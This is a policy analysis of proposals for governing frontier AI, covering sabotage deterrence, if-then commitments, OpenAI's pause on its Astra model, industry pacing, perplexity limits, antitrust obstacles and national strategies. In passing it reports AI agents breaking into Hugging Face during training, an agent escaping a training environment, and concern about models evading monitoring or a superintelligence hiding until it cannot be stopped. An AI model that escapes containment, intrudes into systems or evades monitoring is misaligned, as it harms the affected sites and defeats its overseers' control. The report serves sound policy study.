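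RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that don't rely on sabotage. Mazarr wants America and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their own and preparing society for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would also make the AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker had less to gain. Both proposals follow the Cold War idea that a country is safer when its forces can survive an attack. MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so a government could not fully adopt both approaches. Mazarr's alternative is more attractive if AI advances gradually, as he expects, than if one country could leap ahead in a few months.

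### The race that MAIM rejects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence before China, and he expected the American government to take charge of the effort. Rendall and colleagues report that later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the project that built the first atomic bombs.

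Hendrycks and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would wait while America acquired overwhelming power. The original Manhattan Project could depend on secrecy, but a huge programme of data centres would be easy to notice and attack. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, call such a race self-defeating in the subtitle of their paper *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The main reason to race is the belief that superintelligence brings dominance, and a rival that shares this belief has an equally strong reason to attack.

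Supporters of a race can reply that MAIM would preserve the current balance of power, including the power of authoritarian governments. Wildeford and Delaney describe how America could resist MAIM by fortifying its data centres, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a sabotage standoff without agreed red lines. In MIRI's earlier ratings, the risk of war is high in both cases, but the risk of losing control is lower under sabotage.

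### What a government would have to adopt

A national strategy built on MAIM could pass all five tests if it contained the following:

| Test | What the strategy would contain |
|---|---|
| Named risk | Any state's bid for dominance through superintelligence, or its loss of control over one |
| Trigger | Fully automated AI research, or an earlier sign such as a large concentration of chips |
| Responsible body | Intelligence agencies to watch rival projects, and a military cyber command to disrupt them |
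| Legal power | Authority to sabotage foreign projects and to restrain domestic companies |
| Prepared response | An escalation ladder, contingency plans, and contact with the rival, for example through a US-China channel for AI incidents |

The US government would need power over domestic companies, because it could not credibly ask China to avoid automated AI research while letting American companies pursue it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that restraint would serve America's interests, because a preventive war with a country nearly as powerful would be extremely damaging even if America won.

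No government appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr writes that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking this way so far. He says American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual competition. Intelligence agencies may have secret plans to attack foreign data centres, but such plans would deter a rival only if it knew about them.

The United States may even move in the opposite direction from MAIM, which depends on other states being able to sabotage American AI. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 AI and security experts what would do most to protect AI systems. A national deterrence strategy ranked first in importance, and its purpose would be to stop other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI.

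## Proposals that tie limits to measured capability

Under some proposals, developers test their models for a dangerous capability and accept limits only if they find it, so people do not have to agree beforehand on whether or when the danger will come. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would stop a training run because of its size, whatever the finished model could do.

### If-then commitments

A full if-then commitment names a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguard a developer must have ready once a model has it, and a promise to pause if that safeguard is missing. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will protect the model against theft and stop users from getting that help. The company would also promise to stop work on the model until it can do both.

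Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It has political appeal because a sceptic gives up little by agreeing, as most of the burden arises only if the capability appears. In May 2024 *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors, called on governments to set similar rules in law, which would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, though there was no penalty for breaking either promise.

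Most leading developers now have a safety framework of this kind, though companies still write their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York law requires these developers to publish their frameworks. It calls for a federal law that would add regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

The test is the weakest part. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all of 100 trials. Its true success rate could still be 3%, because a model that good would fail 100 times in a row about once in 20 attempts:

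0.97^100 ≈ 5%

An attacker who ran the same model 1,000 times would expect 30 successes. A developer that waits for proof of a dangerous capability may therefore act too late, and it is safer to act once the developer can no longer rule that capability out. OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026.

### OpenAI reaches its top threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

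A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's models approached these levels quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing.

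OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also stopped *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Under the new monitoring rules, if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm about a serious security breach is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company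 slowing a model over cyber concerns.

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how its framework is read. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for ControlAI, reads it as requiring a halt to development at the Critical level. The framework's own summary calls for sufficient safeguards during development, which implies a halt only while they are missing. OpenAI complied on that second reading, since it stopped the work whose safeguards it thought insufficient and continued the rest, but it was also the judge of what counted as sufficient. By early September it had announced Astra, as Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* records. The UK AI Security Institute later found that Astra, with its safeguards off, could break into a well-defended test network, which suggests that the August warning was justified.

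Having a written threshold in advance seems to have helped, since OpenAI recognised the situation and accepted a costly delay. But it had not prepared much of the response. It devised many of the security and monitoring rules in the weeks around the announcement, and concluded that it needed to go beyond the current framework.

The threshold also did not prevent that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High, the level at which the framework restricts only deployment. Bilge reports that many of the agents responsible were still in training. Testing a capable agent means letting it use a computer, so it can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it.

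The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity went to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each area report to its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* described a single change in leadership. Both sides agree that different people now lead the work on different risks.

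That arrangement could be an improvement if it puts risk specialists beside the engineers who can act on their warnings. It could also leave the job of raising warnings to people responsible for shipping a product. The team never had the final say, because the framework gives oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, a separate group of company leaders. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision.

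### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also worried by how single-mindedly the agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

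Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from current models, so an extra year or two would be worth having. Plan A makes a similar argument for studying strong systems during a delay, although Amodei would keep training and technical progress going.

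His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Banking already has government supervisors who work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
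3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, it had begun working with such evaluators by November, and the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence had encouraged similar steps elsewhere. Amodei now wanted legislation that would also require risk assessments and audits, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still opposed stopping AI development because he thought it was infeasible and would probably let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

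Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its current figures for all three and plans to have its outside evaluators monitor them. The evaluators could check the figures, which readers of the company's website cannot do.

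Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies could help the leader keep its lead. This is a reason to have someone outside the industry set the pace, though it does not show that the present pace is safe. Embedded evaluators would only partly meet the objection because, as Amodei describes them, they can report a broken promise but cannot order a company to stop.

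### Perplexity as a limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

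They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model first learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. The model's *loss* on a token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss:

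Perplexity = *e*^(average loss per token)

Suppose a model gives the correct next token probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625 in four predictions. Its losses are 0.22, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.47, which average 0.69. Its perplexity is *e*^0.69, or about 2, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid a company to go below a set perplexity.

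Better algorithms would weaken a limit on perplexity less than they would weaken MIRI's limit in FLOP, because perplexity usually falls when researchers find a more efficient way to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

Companies would have to calculate loss or perplexity in the same way. If one company's tokens are twice as long as another's, the same quality of prediction gives twice the loss per token, so a loss of 0.69 becomes 1.39 and a perplexity of 2 becomes 4. A common limit would have to correct for this and use a shared test text that no company had trained on.

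A limit based on loss would also need frequent attention. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. If loss then fell four times as fast, companies would take three months to reach a limit meant to last a year.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

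The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica notes. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

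Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable. His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

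How much would a limit on perplexity slow things down? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked at open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At 52%, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months:

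12 / 0.52 ≈ 23

The range is 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The result may also overstate the delay, since companies under a limit would look harder for gains elsewhere. Even so, an extra 11 months is close to the lower end of what Amodei wants.

The proposal is far from being a plan. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Judged by the five tests, the proposal names a risk and suggests how to measure a trigger, but does not set the trigger. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

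### The antitrust obstacle

OpenAI argues that companies must share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But in the United States, companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law.

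*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how a joint pause could violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause looks much like one.

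The risk depends on the design. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then pause work on similar models until the problem is under control.

| Version of the scheme | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
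| Each company separately hires the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | Much higher, because a court might find it illegal *per se* |

The commitments, notifications and penalties that would make a pause effective are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to advise it on the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

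Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one companies could use "individually", each adopting the common limits for itself. This approach is the easiest to abandon. It is probably also the safest legally, though if the companies had negotiated the limits first, a court might still ask whether they had made an agreement.

Government can remove much of the difficulty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could explain when a safety pause would be acceptable. A statute would be clearer, because companies that stop at a threshold set by law are complying with the law rather than conspiring. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could already impose a slowdown with little preparation, starting with a temporary ban on improving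 the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. In June, Felstead considered action by Congress the cleanest solution but saw no sign that it would happen soon.

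## Surveys of national AI strategies, and the plans of middle powers

Most governments cannot limit how fast frontier AI advances, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, but they can still plan for what those developers might build. Researchers have compared the AI strategies of dozens of countries, but most studied how governments balance growth against ethics, and few looked for plans about AGI or loss of control.

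### What most surveys measure

The widest search is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They checked 205 countries and found 95 published strategies by the end of 2025, well above earlier counts of about 60, and another 30 in progress. They coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 of the strategies. Of these, 71 include support for AI research and 68 include ethical use of AI, but they differ more on human rights and public involvement. Because nearly all of them endorse ethical AI, the endorsement is weak evidence of what a government will do, and Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing".

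Older national AI strategies contain little about security. The 31 strategies available in English from 2017 to 2021 give the state a combined 13 functions, such as funding research, opening up data and supporting companies, but none of these is preparing for AI that people cannot control. All 31 cover skills and education, but only eight discuss national security, and those eight mostly propose using AI for defence, policing and border control, or improving cybersecurity.

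African governments also present AI first as an opportunity. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African strategies treat safety unevenly and concentrate on near-term risks.

In an LSE Business Review study that Spill republished, Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers scored the AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Their method does not depend on keywords, so two governments can score alike even if they use different words. The countries fell into four groups that did not match the usual alliances. One group included China, India, Japan and Singapore, and another included South Korea, Canada, France, Germany and Saudi Arabia.

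This is good evidence against sorting the world into American, European and Chinese camps. We can learn little from it about advance planning, because none of the eight themes is safety or security. A government that published a detailed plan for shutting down a rogue model might score higher on regulation, but nothing else in the results would reflect the plan.

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) examines how governments try to persuade. The researchers read 22 European strategies, interviewed three people and spent six months observing committees that were drafting strategies. They found that the documents combine fear with hope to create urgency, often by warning that the country could fall behind. They also note that policy documents sometimes invoke superintelligence to suggest that technology is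 moving fast. A government that uses the word may therefore want its readers to invest in AI rather than prepare for losing control of it.

### Does any government mention AGI?

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) checked whether official documents from eleven countries and the EU addressed AGI, and reported that none did. They suggest that lawmakers may think existing laws are adequate, or that special laws can wait until someone has built AGI.

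The finding is weaker than it sounds. Koundouri and colleagues counted how often ten keywords appeared, including "risk", "safe" and "ethic" but not "AGI", so their word counts cannot confirm the result. They acknowledge that AGI has no consistent working definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a policy deals with it. A law could require safeguards against loss of control without mentioning AGI.

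Their choice of documents matters even more. For India they included the Information Technology Act of 2000, which nobody would expect to discuss AGI. For Britain they left out the 2021 national strategy, which does mention it. Tjondronegoro (2024), in *Strategic AI Governance*, compared 14 leading countries and used very different documents for the same governments:

| Country | Koundouri and colleagues | Tjondronegoro |
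|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2025 action plan and a House of Lords bill | 2021 national strategy |
| United States | Two 2025 memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI | 2019 research and development plan |
| China | Rules for generative AI and other online services | 2017 development plan |
| Japan | 2025 interim report and AI bill | 2019 strategy |
| Canada | Guide to a 2022 bill, and the national strategy | 2021 report by a non-profit council |

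Each selection suits some purposes. Tjondronegoro wanted to know how governments encourage people to adopt AI, and a strategy is a sensible place to look. But showing that a government has never addressed AGI requires searching everything it has published, including strategies, laws and security documents.

Word frequencies are also fragile in short texts. Each of China's ten figures is either zero or close to a multiple of 0.046%. That is what a document of about 2,160 words would produce if no keyword appeared more than three times:

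1 / 2,160 ≈ 0.046%

China's score for "risk" was 0.046%, and one more use of the word would have doubled it. Chinese also has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the English counts of "safe" and "secure" depend partly on the translator. The American decision to rename AI "Super Intelligence" also makes keyword searches less reliable, because a search for superintelligence could now return memos about ordinary office software.

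The main problem is that a mention commits nobody to anything, and better counting would not solve it. A keyword search would count the earlier invented sentence about AI that "may one day escape human control" as a success, but that sentence fails four of the five tests.

People in government may be thinking about AGI even if their country's strategy does not mention it. The Norwegian strategy that Koundouri and colleagues read dates from 2020, but in May 2025 the Norwegian Board of Technology began a project, *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence*, that explores what AGI could mean for Norway. The scenarios might influence a future strategy, but they do not give any agency a duty to act.

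### Counting duties instead of words

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether governments have plans in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define an *AI middle power* as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer of its own but still has influence as a market, a regulator or a participant in international negotiations. Canada qualifies because models from its leading developer, Cohere, fall below the frontier on estimated training compute.

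One survey examined individual provisions in the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and also recorded confirmed absences as findings. It covered systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and serious incident reporting. By the end of July 2026, 16 of the 20 jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

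Two other results are relevant to the five tests. Nearly four times as many prohibitions concerned what someone does with a system as what the system can do, so most would not trigger any action before harm occurred. Almost every body that evaluated AI also lacked the power to act on what it found, so a government can have a safety institute that detects a dangerous model and still have no way to stop it.

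The percentages do not measure how well protected people are. One binding law with serious penalties could matter more than ten guidelines, even if it is a small share of a country's provisions. Assessing protection also requires reading what each law would let officials do.

### Six countries against the five tests

**South Korea** comes closest to having a full plan. Its AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). The paper finds most components of the risk only weakly plausible so far but still supports monitoring them. Under the AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, a developer that trains a system with at least 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce the system's risks and have a way to respond to safety incidents. The science ministry can order a company to correct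 a violation and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order.

That fine is trivial for a frontier developer. GPT-4 would have been well below the compute trigger, and a more dangerous model might be too if a company trained it more efficiently. The Act leaves most of the incident response to the developer and does not set out what the government would do if people could no longer control a model.

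**Japan** has a responsible body with few powers. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 set up a headquarters led by the prime minister, and the cabinet adopted a basic plan under the Act that December. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance, but the Act contains no penalties. Koundouri and colleagues note that officials can still "name and shame" companies that infringe human rights. The Act does not pass the first test, because its examples of harm are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It also sets no trigger. The Act suits a government that wants Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country, but it would be of little use against a developer that refused to cooperate.

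**India** passes the first test, because its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks of AI. They recommend a cross-government governance group, an expert committee to advise it, and a national database of AI incidents. However, they call a separate AI law unnecessary for now and favour voluntary measures backed by existing statutes. They do not specify a capability that would oblige anyone to act. The incident database would help officials learn from small failures, but it would record a failure only after it had happened.

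**Australia** has moved away from binding rules. In 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and in May 2025 Koundouri and colleagues described the country as moving towards binding standards. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government relied on existing laws instead and promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test new systems. The institute's brief covers emerging capabilities and harms in general, and it can only advise regulators, whose powers come from laws written for other purposes.

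**Singapore** relies on detailed voluntary guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to decide beforehand which actions need a person's approval. These are sensible precautions for a bank or hospital that uses agents. But an organisation that deploys an agent usually did not train the underlying model, so it may be unable to correct a dangerous tendency even though it can restrict the agent's access.

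**Canada** has binding AI rules mainly for its own officials. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. A federal directive requires risk assessments and human oversight when departments automate decisions. The directive gives some protection against gradual loss of control, but gives the government no authority over a company training a frontier model. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024, does research and cannot order a developer to stop. Canadian officials have nonetheless helped explore superintelligence in unusual detail.

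### The Canadian scenarios

On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. In 2026 Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*, which gives their own views and is not government policy.

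They built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. With five, two and three possible answers, that makes

5 × 2 × 3 = 30

combinations. They chose five scenarios, and favoured extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | One proposed preparation |
|---|---|---|
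| AI stalls near its 2026 level | Misuse as AI spreads | Stronger cyber defences |
| AI stops just short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Joint limits on how far countries automate |
| Several superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners | Agreements on military uses |
| One superintelligence that people can control | Global tyranny | Checks on whoever controls it |
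| Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Power to prevent its creation anywhere |

The choice of scenarios doesn't indicate how likely each one is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that human control of superintelligence by 2030 is unlikely, but they included two scenarios that assume it because some companies are aiming for it. They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. In the earlier worked example, acting early was worthwhile if the chance of a disaster was above 1.5%, but the 5% here is the chance that AGI or superintelligence arrives, which might go well.

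Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into two kinds. "No regrets" measures, such as incident monitoring and protection for whistleblowers, would help in most scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as an emergency shutdown plan for a rogue superintelligence, are meant for particular scenarios. They recommend that governments start on both now, rather than keep the second kind in reserve as they normally would, because sudden progress might leave no time later.

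This advice is hard to follow in full because some of the bets conflict. If AI stalls, they want governments to remove regulatory barriers to speed up adoption. If it stops just short of AGI, they want countries to consider joint limits on adoption to keep people involved in decisions. A government that thoroughly removes the barriers makes such limits harder to achieve. They also call the cost of acting now "relatively modest" without estimating it. That description is plausible for a whistleblower law, but much less so for stockpiles and backup systems that could run a country without the internet.

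To contain a rogue superintelligence in an emergency, governments might have to isolate or destroy the data centre running it, or shut down the internet and much of the world's computing. Workshop participants also discussed using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics, but recognised that this could cause mass starvation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider prevention far safer, since a superintelligence might hide until people could no longer stop it.

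### What a country without a frontier developer can do

Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can constrain frontier developers through their own laws, and thinks these countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI. Foreign rules may change less than they appear to, because a company can sell the same model in two countries while giving customers detailed safety documents in one and minimal documents in the other. Schwab and colleagues, who set out to test Leicht's argument, accept that middle powers cannot license companies abroad, but argue that these countries can close many gaps in their own rules without waiting for an international agreement.

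Some middle powers also influence the supply of hardware. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips use. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) advises the Dutch government to build on its own interests and strengths instead of copying another country's strategy. Following this advice could mean deciding in advance what safeguards to seek in any agreement to limit AI chips. This influence is limited, because a country that acted alone in withholding equipment would face heavy pressure from its allies and might encourage others to build a replacement.

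Countries with less influence can still prepare for negotiations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the United States and China refuse to cooperate, other governments should lay the foundations for an agreement that both could join later. When discussing whether American politics might weaken the alliance with Canada, some participants suggested a less comfortable alternative, which was simply to hope to be on America's good side when it developed superintelligence.

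Defence at home depends much less on foreign goodwill. A middle power can use a developer's report as its trigger, even if it has no frontier developer of its own and does not test models itself. For example, its government could decide that whenever a developer reports that a model might have critical hacking abilities, the national cyber agency will order hospitals, banks and power companies to install urgent security updates and check their backups within a week. OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August 2026 would have triggered such a plan. The plan could pass all five tests if it named the risk of AI-driven attacks and a law gave the agency power over those organisations, even though the government had no power over OpenAI.

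The plan would rely on the developer to report what it found, or on a foreign safety institute to publish its results. It would fail if a company kept a dangerous model secret, or if an open-weight model was more capable than anyone had realised. Backups and manual procedures would help even then, as they would after an ordinary cyberattack, but they would not be enough against a superintelligence that nobody could control. To prevent one, a middle power would need the cooperation of the country where the developer was building it.

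## United Kingdom: from one sentence in 2021 to the measures of 2026

The British government wrote about uncontrolled AGI earlier than most other governments. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said that it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Koundouri and colleagues left this strategy out of their search.

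The strategy backed this sentence with little action. The Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across departments. Officials would ask security experts and leading researchers how the public sector could reduce catastrophic risks, and would follow technical progress more closely. These plans involved only study, and created no new powers to restrict AI or duties for companies.

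### Bletchley and the safety institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government built the technical capacity that the strategy had lacked. It set up a taskforce on frontier AI with an initial £100 million, and in November turned it into the AI Safety Institute. That month it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, partly through "unintended issues of control". Several leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release.

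The agreement on testing had no legal force. According to Wired-Gov, a Commons committee was concerned in 2024 by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although such testing was meant to be a major part of its work.

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The planned bill would have made the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and made the institute independent, according to BABL AI's *Tony Blair Institute Urges Comprehensive AI Legislation*. The government has never introduced the bill. In 2025 ministers postponed it and discussed a broader one that would also cover copyright.

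Meanwhile the government turned towards growth. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur. Clifford had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government endorsed all 50 of his recommendations. One was to make regulators pay more attention to enabling safe innovation. In a statement to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented the plan as a way to grow the economy and rebuild public services.

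In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It gained a team on criminal misuse and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus. It kept its research on loss of control, so the change mattered less for superintelligence than the new name might suggest. AISI remained a government research body that depended on companies' cooperation.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

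Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also criticised Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, calling it a clear conflict of interest.

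The government made written statement HCWS314 to Parliament on 7 September. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September asking him to support the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

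The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill. Such bills seldom pass without government support. The next debate on Sobel's bill was scheduled for 13 November.

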